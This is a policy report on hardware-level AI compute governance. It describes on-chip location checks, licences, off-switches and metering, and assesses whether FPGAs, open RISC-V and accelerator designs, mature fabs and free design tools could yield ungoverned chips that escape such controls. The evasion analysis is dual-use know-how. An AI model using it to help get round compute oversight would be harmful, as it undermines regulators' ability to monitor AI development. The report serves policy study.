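# FPGAs, open chip designs and older fabs as ways around on-chip controls

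## On-chip controls and the chips that would lack them

An on-chip control is a function inside a computing chip that reports on, licenses or limits the chip's use to help enforce a law or an agreement. Most proposals concern AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. The usual example is the H100 from the US company Nvidia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the common rationale. Large training runs need so much hardware and electricity that outsiders can detect them, governments can withhold advanced chips from particular buyers, and regulators can measure computing by counting arithmetic operations. Training data, algorithms and finished models are harder to detect, withhold or measure.

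An on-chip control restricts only the chips that contain it. Someone could avoid it by using an ungoverned chip, which does the same computing without the control. There are two ways to get one without smuggling or tampering. One is to load a freely available design onto a reconfigurable chip, and the other is to have a separate chip made at an older factory that regulators watch less closely. Whether either matters depends mostly on how much computing power it provides. An ungoverned chip too slow to train or run a large model would leave an AI agreement largely intact, even if the chip were easy to make.

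### What the controls would do

The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply, making the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up, provided that the chip's secret key has stayed inside the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that a software-only version looks feasible and fairly cheap. Ansari quotes a cost of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with inspections, inventory tools and satellite positioning. Tavenner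 (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only timed signals and physical inspections met all four of their criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

A renewable licence goes further, because the chip stops working properly without fresh permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design with thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip, each controlling a simple but essential piece of logic. A block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and tops up a usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

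The same design serves as an off-switch. No authority can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown location, so Petrie's design turns the chip off unless somebody keeps renewing its allowance. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, and any allowance granted after that runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ansari describes a gentler RAND proposal, under which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its speed.

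Metering means counting the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator can compare the total with a legal threshold or the chip can stop at a cap. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) can access them. Ansari therefore judges them the weakest basis for a meter that has to withstand a hostile owner.

The most ambitious idea is a guarantee processor, a second, smaller processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and handles everything that passes in and out. It could meter computation, check licences, confirm location and keep verifiable records of a training run. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Nobody has published a figure for how much passing everything through a second processor would slow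 the chip.

### How ready they are

Ansari's taxonomy, from April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering work but no new research), requires R&D (plausible, but no working prototype) and speculative. Several, such as billing records and inspections, don't involve the chip itself. The rest are sorted as follows.

| Control | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
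| Location check, software only | Near-term |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Renewable licence | Near-term on existing commercial security features; requires R&D if it must resist a state |
| Off-switch | Requires R&D |
| Metering of operations | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Built-in limits on links between chips | Speculative |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

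Ansari rates two enforcement mechanisms, export controls and a cloud company's power to suspend an account, as deployable today. Enforcement built into the chip is less mature, as are metering and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. A treaty would need these three most.

Ansari based the ratings on published literature and used the more cautious source where sources disagreed, so the ratings may lag slightly behind the engineering. Since then, Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, have simulated adjustable limits on the memory system of an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor. In the simulation, cutting a single memory resource to an eighth slowed AI work by up to 80% and required very little added circuitry. They too describe most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals. Location checks are further along. On 30 November 2026,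 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies where chips are. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. So for most of a decade, the obvious choice for someone evading the controls would be an ordinary AI accelerator made before the rule. Smuggling adds to the supply of these chips. Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Evaders would have reason to turn to reconfigurable chips and older factories mainly once the old accelerators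 had worn out or come under some kind of registry.

### The law in December 2026

US law does not yet require any of these controls. The closest proposal is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered high-performance AI chips in the export-control classes 3A090 and 4A090. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the text at length, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that much of it is slow to take effect and optional. Within a year of enactment (180 days in the original bill), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one. Commerce would choose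 the mechanism, which need not be on the chip; periodic audits at the buyer's premises would qualify. Stronger mechanisms would wait for an assessment due two years after enactment. Commerce would then have two more years in which it could require them, but it would not have to.

There has been dispute over whether even the basic version is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' lobby, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Still, Nvidia's decision to impose a tracking tool on its own customers makes it hard to argue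 that the mandates are infeasible, at least for location.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to fold the bill and two other export measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still listed all three as candidates for inclusion. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the package needed, but the final text had not yet appeared. The March version is therefore the best available guide to the wording,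 though the negotiators may have changed it.

Even if the Act passes unchanged, it would cover only exported AI chips. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips that a foreign firm designs and builds without US technology. Routinely covering reconfigurable chips and small custom designs would take a rule that put controls into every computing device, and such a rule is only an idea.

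### From source code to working chip

Engineers describe a chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, much as programmers write software. This source code may be secret, licensed for a fee or open to anyone. Design software converts the code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, a drawing of every layer of transistors and wiring. In a step called tapeout, the designer sends the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry makes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer, and its factory (or fab) prints the patterns one after another onto a silicon wafer. A packaging firm cuts the wafer into many copies of the chip, encloses each with its electrical connections and tests it. Finally, an assembler mounts the package on a circuit board, and firmware is loaded.

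Controls would be added at different points along this path. Petrie's security blocks would be written into the source code, and the public key they use to check licences is part of the circuit, so the masks fix both permanently. Secret keys unique to each chip are added during manufacture, as with the H100. A guarantee processor would be added during packaging or on the board, and a software location check would come last, with the firmware. Petrie notes that modern chips already use many third-party blocks, so adding a security block would be routine. Anyone who has the source code and can find a factory could leave the block out just as easily.

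Instead of finding a factory to make a chip, someone can use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose function is set after it leaves the fab. An FPGA contains a grid of small configurable circuits and switchable wires, along with some ready-made multipliers and memories. The owner loads a file, called the bitstream, that determines how they all connect. Depending on the bitstream, the same chip can process radio signals or act as a general-purpose processor or a modest AI accelerator. The manufacturer therefore has no chance to inspect the design during production, and production records don't show what the chip will eventually compute. This flexibility makes a design larger and slower on an FPGA than in fixed silicon.

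A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), avoids that penalty because its circuits are permanent. But it needs a tapeout, and so a foundry willing to make it. Its performance also depends heavily on the manufacturing process. Engineers call each generation of process a node and name it in nanometres. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller one means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation. From here on, *mature* means 28 nanometres or larger, and *advanced* means 16/14 nanometres or smaller.

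Advanced chips are made in few enough places to monitor. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities for chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023, and below 7 nanometres the main manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel the only others. US rules already press foundries to presume that certain advanced chips from unvetted designers are controlled AI chips, and a November 2026 rule made that presumption harder to rebut, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Mature fabs are far more numerous and make parts for cars, appliances and industrial machines. Even if their owners cooperated, controls on the chips they make would be less secure. Part of Petrie's defence is that features below about 7 nanometres are too fine for the most common circuit-editing tools, and chips made on older processes lack that protection.

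### Who would want one, and how much computing is a lot

Ansari divides adversaries by how they might attack a control. Commercial firms would look for logical flaws. Well-funded non-state groups could manage some physical attacks, while a state laboratory could probably take apart any single chip but not alter thousands economically. Avoiding the control altogether depends less on laboratory skill than on access to designs, money and factories, so a slightly different division is more useful for that case.

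A small group can buy openly sold hardware, adapt open designs and perhaps order a small batch of chips. A company can pay for a design team and a full production run, but it has a registered address, suppliers and a lot to lose. The main adversary Petrie considers, a clandestine non-state project with $1 billion, would have a company's means without that exposure, which is a demanding case and probably a rare one. A state may own fabs or be able to direct them. It can also decline to require controls, which leaves its chips ungoverned but counts as evasion only if the state has signed an agreement.

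How much computing these actors would need depends on the rule they want to get around. Some rules count the total FLOP in a training run (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110, a US order in force from October 2023 until January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26, and Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to match.

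Other rules limit the size of a cluster, regardless of what it computes. The strictest is in the draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The US rule of November 2026 has a higher threshold and a narrower purpose, and places no general cap on data centres. It requires a licence for advanced chips destined for a data centre, or a set of linked data centres, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

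TPP, for total processing performance, is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by the bit length keeps chipmakers from inflating the figure with low-precision arithmetic. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

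With 8-bit numbers the H100 runs about twice as fast, and the product comes out the same.

To put the training thresholds on the same scale, suppose a chip sustains 40% of its peak speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. One H100 then performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

| Yardstick | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training run | 10^25 FLOP | about 800 for a year |
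| Former US order, training run | 10^26 FLOP | about 8,000 for a year |
| MIRI draft treaty, cluster | 16 H100s (about 250,000 TPP) | 16 |
| US remote-access rule, data centre | 12,000,000 TPP | about 760 |

A cluster right at the US threshold would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and one at MIRI's limit would need about 50 years. FPGAs or mature-node chips could therefore be good enough to breach a strict treaty and still be nearly useless for training a large model from scratch. TPP also overstates the usefulness of slow chips in bulk, because it adds up peak arithmetic and ignores memory and the links between chips. Several thousand weak processors with the combined TPP of 760 H100s would usually get less training done than the H100s.

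## Open processor and AI accelerator designs

Anyone who wants an ungoverned chip needs a design for it. Universities, companies and Chinese state institutes publish many designs that anyone is free to copy and change. The best open general-purpose processors come close to commercial ones from a few years ago. Open AI accelerators are much further behind. Matching the peak speed of a single H100 would take about 280 copies of one of the most capable open accelerators built so far.

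### A standard, a core and a chip

RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is an instruction set, which is a list of the commands a processor must obey, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory, with a binary code for each. A program compiled for RISC-V can run on any processor that supports the commands it uses. The standard contains no circuits. In *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang compares it to a dictionary, since companies can design secret processors to an open standard just as people can write secret documents in openly defined words. RISC-V is free. Its main rivals are x86, which belongs to Intel and AMD, and the instruction set of the British company Arm, which charges for licences.

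An open core is one step closer to hardware than an open instruction set. It is the source code of a particular processor, under a licence that lets others copy and change it. Many RISC-V processors are not open in this sense. Alibaba's XuanTie C950, a server processor on a 5-nanometre process, is a commercial design in which only the instruction set is open, although The Standard's *Alibaba unveils next gen chip for agentic AI* described it as having an "open-source RISC-V chip architecture". The US firm SiFive sells licences to its RISC-V cores, and Nvidia puts RISC-V controllers in its own products, as CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* notes.

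RISC-V's popularity is a poor guide to the supply of chips without on-chip controls. Ni Guangnan, a Chinese academician and prominent advocate of the standard, puts its share of the world processor market at 25%, according to the technology news site 快科技's *开源芯片挡不住！中美RISC-V合作反而加深* (2026). But most uses so far have been in embedded devices such as disk-drive controllers.

Turning a core into a chip takes much more work. The designer has to add memory controllers and connections to other chips, produce a layout for a specific foundry's process, and check all of it. Someone using an FPGA can skip the foundry layout, and the same source code can often be used for both an FPGA and a custom chip.

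### The strongest open processors

The fastest open cores come from XiangShan, a project led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its engineers report scores on SPEC CPU2006, an old but standard set of test programs. Dividing a score by the clock speed in gigahertz shows roughly how much work a core does per clock cycle.

XiangShan's documentation lists the first generation, which the team sent for manufacture in 2021, at 1.3 GHz on a 28-nanometre process and about 7 points per GHz. In *XiangShan*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a test chip of the second generation, Nanhu, at 2.5 GHz and about 10 points per GHz. They compare Nanhu with the Cortex-A76, an Arm phone core from 2018, and the third generation, Kunminghu, with Arm's Neoverse N2, a server core from the early 2020s. Kunminghu scored between 44 and 50 points at 3 GHz, but only in simulation.

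In March 2026 the Academy announced a XiangShan core that scores 16.5 points per GHz. Design & Reuse's *China's tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026) gave no process or clock speed for it. Alibaba's C950 scores over 70 points at 3.2 GHz, or about 22 per GHz, so the best open core still scores about a quarter less per GHz than the best commercial RISC-V core.

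Three other well-known open cores are BOOM, from the University of California, Berkeley; CVA6, which began at ETH Zurich; and the C910, which Alibaba published. *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores* (Fu, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2025) compared CVA6 and the C910 on the same 22-nanometre process. CVA6 starts instructions in order, while the C910 can start a later instruction when an earlier one is waiting for data. The C910 completed 119.5% more instructions per clock cycle than the basic CVA6 and took up 75% more area.

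| Core | Published clock speed | Process | Roughly comparable commercial core |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | 1.7 GHz | 22 nm | Simple embedded processors |
| BOOM | 1 GHz | 28 nm | Arm Cortex-A72 (a later version, per tick only) |
| C910 | 2 to 2.5 GHz | 12 nm | Arm Cortex-A73 |
| XiangShan Nanhu | 2.5 GHz | 14 nm (the design target) | Arm Cortex-A76 |
| XiangShan Kunminghu | 3 GHz, simulated | Not stated | Arm Neoverse N2 |

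These cores could run a web server or an ordinary computer, but they are weak at AI. Kunminghu has four vector units, each 128 bits wide. Even if all four multiplied and added 16-bit numbers every clock cycle, a core at 3 GHz would perform only 0.19 trillion operations per second, or about 3 TPP. Matching one H100 would take roughly 5,000 cores. An evader would be more likely to use an open core to supervise an AI accelerator on the same chip. Wang and colleagues list a 5-nanometre AI accelerator among their industrial partners' projects.

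### Grids of multiply-add units

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which consists of a huge number of multiplications and additions. Many AI accelerators do this with a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. In a common arrangement, each unit first stores one weight, a number set during training. Input values enter at the left edge and move one unit to the right each clock cycle. Each unit multiplies the passing value by its weight, adds the total arriving from above and sends the new total down. The finished sums come out at the bottom.

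The arrangement saves memory traffic. A grid with *n* units on each side does *n*² multiply-adds per tick but reads only *n* new input values, because it uses each value *n* times on its way across. Counting a multiplication and an addition separately,

operations per second = 2 × *n*² × clock rate.

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip for the company's own data centres, had a 256 × 256 grid running at 700 MHz, which gives about 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. To match the H100's 8-bit peak at 1 GHz, a single grid would need about 1,000 units on each side. Such a grid would not be hard to describe in source code, because every unit is the same and the designer may only have to change one number. Paying for the silicon and keeping that many units supplied with data would be much harder.

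### The open accelerators

Nvidia published NVDLA in 2017. It does inference (running a finished model) and specialises in the operations of image-recognition networks. Its largest standard version has 2,048 8-bit multiply-add units. Gemmini, from Berkeley, generates source code for the grid size and number format the user chooses. Its default is a 16 × 16 grid of 8-bit units. Vortex, from Georgia Tech, is a programmable graphics processor (GPU) with an extended RISC-V instruction set. Its developers fitted 32 cores onto a large FPGA.

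Google's Coral NPU is for small devices such as phones, cameras, robots and sensors (Shvartsman, *Google Opens Coral NPU*). OpenTPU, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, models Google's first TPU in Python.

Training requires more of a chip than inference does. The chip has to work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, keep intermediate results in memory while it does so, and usually handle floating-point numbers. NVDLA, Coral NPU and OpenTPU are for inference only. Vortex and a floating-point Gemmini could do the arithmetic for training, but at these sizes only for very small models.

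Occamy is the most relevant design for large-scale AI, although it was also intended for scientific computing. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two chiplets (small chips that share a package) with 432 RISC-V cores in total. Its designers had it made on a 12-nanometre process, so it needed an advanced fab. It performs up to 876 billion 64-bit operations per second, or 56 TPP. On dense arithmetic, it is roughly as energy-efficient as the Nvidia A100.

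| Design | Published size | Approximate peak TPP | Copies needed to equal one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occamy | 432 cores, on silicon | 56 | 280 |
| NVDLA | 2,048 multiply-add units, at an assumed 1 GHz | 33 | 480 |
| Gemmini | 16 × 16 grid, at an assumed 1 GHz | 4 | 3,900 |
| Coral NPU | About 512 billion 8-bit operations per second | 4 | 3,900 |
| Vortex | 32 cores on an FPGA at 200 MHz | 0.8 | 19,000 |

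It would take about 4,500 Occamys to reach the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty. A determined company could put many copies of an open design on one large chip, so these ratios apply only to existing chips.

Scheffler and colleagues also ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from 2021, on Occamy. They report a peak of 490 tokens (word fragments) per second when processing a text all at once, which is hard to reconcile with the hardware. A model of this size needs about 12 billion operations per token, so that speed would take 5.9 trillion operations per second, but Occamy's 16-bit peak is about 3.5 trillion. Perhaps the reported speed is for only part of the model.

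### What is still missing

Occamy's cores are open, but its makers bought the memory interface from Rambus and the basic circuit cells from Arm, and used commercial software for the layout. The memory interface is probably the hardest part to replace. Large models need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right next to the processor. The circuits that drive signals to those stacks are partly analogue, and engineers have to adapt and test them for each manufacturing process, so source code alone is not enough.

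Links between chips are another weakness. Occamy's two chiplets exchange up to 64 gigabits per second. The two halves of Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100, exchange 10 terabytes per second, which is hundreds of times faster even if the two figures count the two directions differently. Training a large model also requires fast links between packages and between servers, and a compiler that can divide the work among thousands of chips. For GPT-J, Scheffler and colleagues used an implementation that researchers had already written for this type of hardware. An evader would have to do similar work for other models, or write a compiler that does it automatically.

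Fu and colleagues describe more mundane obstacles. BOOM and XiangShan use Chisel, a hardware language that commercial design tools support poorly, although the XiangShan team also provides its code in Verilog, which is more common. The C910 came with non-standard memory and debugging connections.

Several of these gaps have narrowed since the start of 2025. Fu and colleagues replaced the C910's non-standard connections and ran Linux on the modified design using an FPGA. In 2024 the XiangShan team was still working on a network for connecting many cores on one chip. By March 2026 it had one, which Xinhua (2026) called the first open-source design of its kind. According to 钛媒体's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*, RISC-V servers also got a common hardware specification in 2026, which should make it easier to run the same software on different makers' machines.

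Progress on memory has been much more modest. NLnet's grant *Open-source accelerator platform for large FPGAs*, which began in November 2025, funds work on an open memory controller and PCIe link (the standard connection to a host computer) for affordable FPGA cards. The controller is for DDR3, a memory standard from 2007. A typical DDR3 module delivers about 13 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100's memory.

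The next designs from Occamy's makers show how much performance the open cores could deliver. Ramora would link its chiplets 16 times faster than Occamy does. Ogopogo, a concept for a 7-nanometre process, would perform 10.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or about 660 TPP, so matching an H100's TPP would take 24 of them. Scheffler and colleagues calculate that Ogopogo would deliver 19% more computing per unit of area than the B200 after adjusting for the difference in manufacturing process. That comparison seems to use 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI and takes up only a small share of the B200's silicon.

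### Hardware written by AI

Chip design has always needed scarce specialists, but AI coding agents are beginning to reduce that need. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *an open hardware tpu on your desk* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote most of the code to turn OpenTPU into a working circuit. The lab used a board costing about $300, with a small Xilinx FPGA and a USB connection to a computer.

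A staff member set goals in plain English and reviewed the agents' changes. The agents first practised on simple tasks, such as blinking a light and exchanging data over USB. They then translated the Python model into SystemVerilog, a standard hardware language, in seven stages that covered the systolic array, the weight memory, the instruction decoder, the activation functions and the link to the computer. After a few days, the simulated circuit gave the same answer as the Python model on a matrix multiplication. Getting it to work on the physical board was harder. The agents could not see what the board was doing, so the lab used the board's lights to show which state the circuit was in. The agents also kept notes from each session to read in the next.

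On a test with 200 vectors, the board's results matched those of NumPy, a standard numerical library. The board ran about twice as fast as the Python simulator, or four times as fast counting only the computation. This is a weak comparison because software simulations of hardware are slow. An ordinary processor with optimised software was faster than the board on small inputs. The board spent most of its time waiting for USB. A card with a PCIe connection would avoid much of that delay, but the lab did not test one.

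The experiment is better evidence about design labour than about computing power. A small library research group got a working accelerator in a few weeks, using a clear specification and automatic tests at each step. In 2025 the QiMeng project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences went beyond translation and reported an automatically designed processor about as fast as Arm's Cortex-A53, a small phone core from 2012. Neither project supplied an HBM interface or a layout for an advanced process. If agents learn to produce those too, a small group's main obstacles will be money and access to a factory.

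### The argument over restricting RISC-V

Some US lawmakers want to slow the spread of open designs. In a November 2023 letter to the Commerce Secretary, a bipartisan group of representatives argued that Western firms dominate the intellectual property behind most processors, so governments can require a licence before a Chinese company gets it (House Select Committee on China, 2023). RISC-V lets Chinese companies develop advanced chips without such a licence. The group pointed out that the Commerce Department could require US persons to obtain an export licence before working with China on RISC-V.

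*Understanding "RISC-y Business"* (Mitchell, 2023) gives perhaps the best case for this position, without endorsing it. Open technology gives every country a common base that usually trails the best proprietary work. When relations are calm, raising that base speeds up progress for everyone. When war seems possible, a country that is ahead may accept slower progress to keep its lead. On this view, lawmakers who want less open collaboration can still understand how useful it is.

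Critics doubt that a restriction would preserve any lead. Bunnie mainly objects that it would reduce American participation in an important technology and strengthen Arm, which already dominates the market for embedded processors. He adds that policing the use of an established standard is impractical, just as no one can keep a published book away from a country's enemies. CSET pointed out in January 2024 that RISC-V International, which manages the standard, had moved from the United States to Switzerland. The US government could bar American firms from taking part, but the Chinese firms would probably carry on without them. CSIS adds that members can develop the standard together without sharing the chip designs on which they compete.

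CSET also noted that AI chips typically use their makers' own instruction sets, so RISC-V did not yet threaten controls on them. It expected a problem later if the performance threshold for export controls never rises, because even the processors in phones and ordinary computers may eventually cross it, and RISC-V would then help China design its own.

Current export law favours the critics. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the main US export regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough to qualify. The exemption does not cover physical chips, so a chip based on open code can still need an export licence.

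There are exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files ready to use in a machine that makes guns or certain gun parts. The gun exception is the nearest precedent for restricting open chip designs. But it would fit a core's source code poorly, because the code needs months of further work before a factory can use it. A finished chip layout or an FPGA bitstream would fit better.

Work on standards has a separate exemption, because engineers often discuss ideas before publishing them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified it in July 2024 in response to worries about meetings with organisations on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, according to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*. WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* reported that BIS had concluded that keeping US firms out of standards work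 harmed national security. Under BIS's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity*, the exemption applies only if the standard is public or intended for publication, and the technology is either uncontrolled or in a few permitted categories.

Senator Mark Warner (2025) urged BIS to consider applying its "deemed export" power to US contributions to open projects that blacklisted Chinese firms help govern. That power treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer and former Commerce official, told Reuters (carried by Dawn) that regulating open discussion of technology is rarer than regulating products but not impossible. In August 2026, the rule on published technology still had no exception for chip designs.

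Even a strict rule would do little about ungoverned chips. The fastest open core is Chinese, and Occamy's makers are in Switzerland and Italy. A US rule could discourage future work on American designs such as BOOM and Gemmini, but people worldwide already have copies. It also wouldn't affect HBM supply or access to advanced fabs, which limit open AI hardware much more than the instruction set does.

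Restricting open designs could also hinder efforts to build on-chip controls. Google helped to found OpenTitan in 2018 to develop an open root of trust, a small security circuit that checks whether a device is running approved firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, a similar design for use inside larger data-centre chips. Both use RISC-V cores. A licence check or location report could use a circuit like these, and rival governments could each inspect the source code for hidden functions. They would still need a way to confirm that the manufactured chip matched the code.

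## Free chip design software and documented FPGA formats

Design software has to convert an open core's source code before an FPGA or a factory can use it, and most of that software comes from a few companies. FPGA makers supply the tools for their own chips, while Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate custom-chip tools. A government could ask these companies to screen designs or turn away customers. Free tools would make these measures less effective, but only for some hardware. They work well for small or old FPGAs and adequately for custom chips at 130 nanometres. They don't cover the largest FPGAs, and there is little evidence that they can produce a working advanced chip.

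### From source code to bitstream

The configurable circuits in an FPGA are mostly lookup tables and flip-flops. A lookup table stores the output of a small logic function for every combination of inputs, and a flip-flop holds one bit from one clock cycle to the next. Design software builds a circuit out of these parts in four steps.

The first step is synthesis, in which Yosys, the usual open tool, turns source code in a language such as Verilog into a netlist, a list of the parts the circuit needs and the connections between them. A program called nextpnr then uses the netlist, and a file that matches signals to the chip's pins, to assign each part a position on the FPGA (placement) and select the switches and wires that connect the parts (routing). Finally, a small packing program converts the routed design into a bitstream. Each FPGA family needs its own packing program because each has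 its own bitstream format.

These tools can beat outdated commercial software. Maló (2026), in *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6*, compared them with ISE, the software that Xilinx (now part of AMD) supplied for those two old chip families. Of the 67 open-source designs tested on a Spartan-3E chip, both flows could build 45. With both set to optimise for speed, the open flow used 21% less of the chip. Its critical path, the slowest signal path, which limits clock speed, was 8% shorter on average. In its quickest mode, the open flow still saved space but had a 12% longer critical path. Xilinx has not changed ISE since 2013, so current commercial software would be a harder test.

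### From source code to chip layout

A custom chip takes more steps, and these depend on the foundry's process design kit (PDK). The kit describes the manufacturing rules and the transistors' electrical behaviour, and usually comes with a library of ready-made logic gates. ocdcpro's *Digital Flow* and OpenROAD's *User Guide* divide the work roughly as follows.

| Step | Input | Output | Open tool |
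|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Source code, timing targets, gate library | Netlist of logic gates | Yosys |
| Floorplan | Netlist | Chip outline, with space for memories, power lines and pins | OpenROAD |
| Placement | Floorplan and netlist | A position for every gate | OpenROAD |
| Clock tree | Placed gates | Wiring plan that delivers the clock signal everywhere at nearly the same time | OpenROAD |
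| Routing | Placed gates and clock tree | Wires on each metal layer | OpenROAD |
| Checks | Routed design | Reports on timing, manufacturing rules and any mismatch with the netlist | OpenROAD, Magic, KLayout, Netgen |
| Layout file | Routed design | GDSII file with the shapes on every layer | KLayout, Magic |

The order is not strict. Designers repeat some checks on the finished layout file, and if one fails, they may have to revise the floorplan or even the source code.

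LibreLane runs all these tools as one automated flow. It succeeds OpenLane, which came from Efabless, a company that has since closed. The nonprofit FOSSi Foundation now maintains LibreLane, and in March 2026 it released a version that can lay out a complete chip, including the ring of contacts around its edge (FOSSi Foundation, 2026).

Foundries normally share their process design kits only under a confidentiality agreement. The first big exception was a Google-led kit for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. According to the FOSSi Foundation's *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* (2025), it was the first kit for a real manufacturing process that anyone could use without lengthy legal agreements. There are now also open kits for GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process and for 130-nanometre processes at IHP, a German research institute.

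At finer nodes, the design kit becomes an obstacle even though the software is free. OpenROAD supports processes from GlobalFoundries at 55 and 12 nanometres, Intel at 22 and 16, and TSMC at 65, but its developers can't share those kits. The open 7-nanometre kit they offer is for research and doesn't describe a process that any factory runs. A foundry can therefore decide who can design for its finer processes before anyone submits a layout.

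### How the open tools compare

Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP*, ran two blocks of a particle-physics chip through an open flow and a commercial one, both with IHP's 130-nanometre kit and a 50 MHz clock. *ForgeEDA* (2025) compared only the synthesis step, using Yosys and Synopsys's Design Compiler. *Basilisk* (2024), a paper on an open Linux-capable chip, made a similar comparison after the chip's designers had spent considerable effort tuning Yosys.

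| Comparison | Area, open ÷ commercial | Critical path, open ÷ commercial | Power, open ÷ commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and colleagues, control block | 1.5 | Same clock speed | 2.2 |
| Freitas and colleagues, noise filter | 2.1 | Same clock speed | 3.3 |
| *ForgeEDA*, average of 16 designs | 1.8 | 1.2 | Not reported |
| *Basilisk*, after tuning | Under 1.5 | Under 1.5 | Not reported |

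The power figures are estimates from simulation and two blocks are a small sample, but the results are consistent. An open flow uses roughly 50% more area when experts tune it, and about twice the area in less favourable cases. Yosys also failed on four of the 20 designs in *ForgeEDA* because it could not read their source code.

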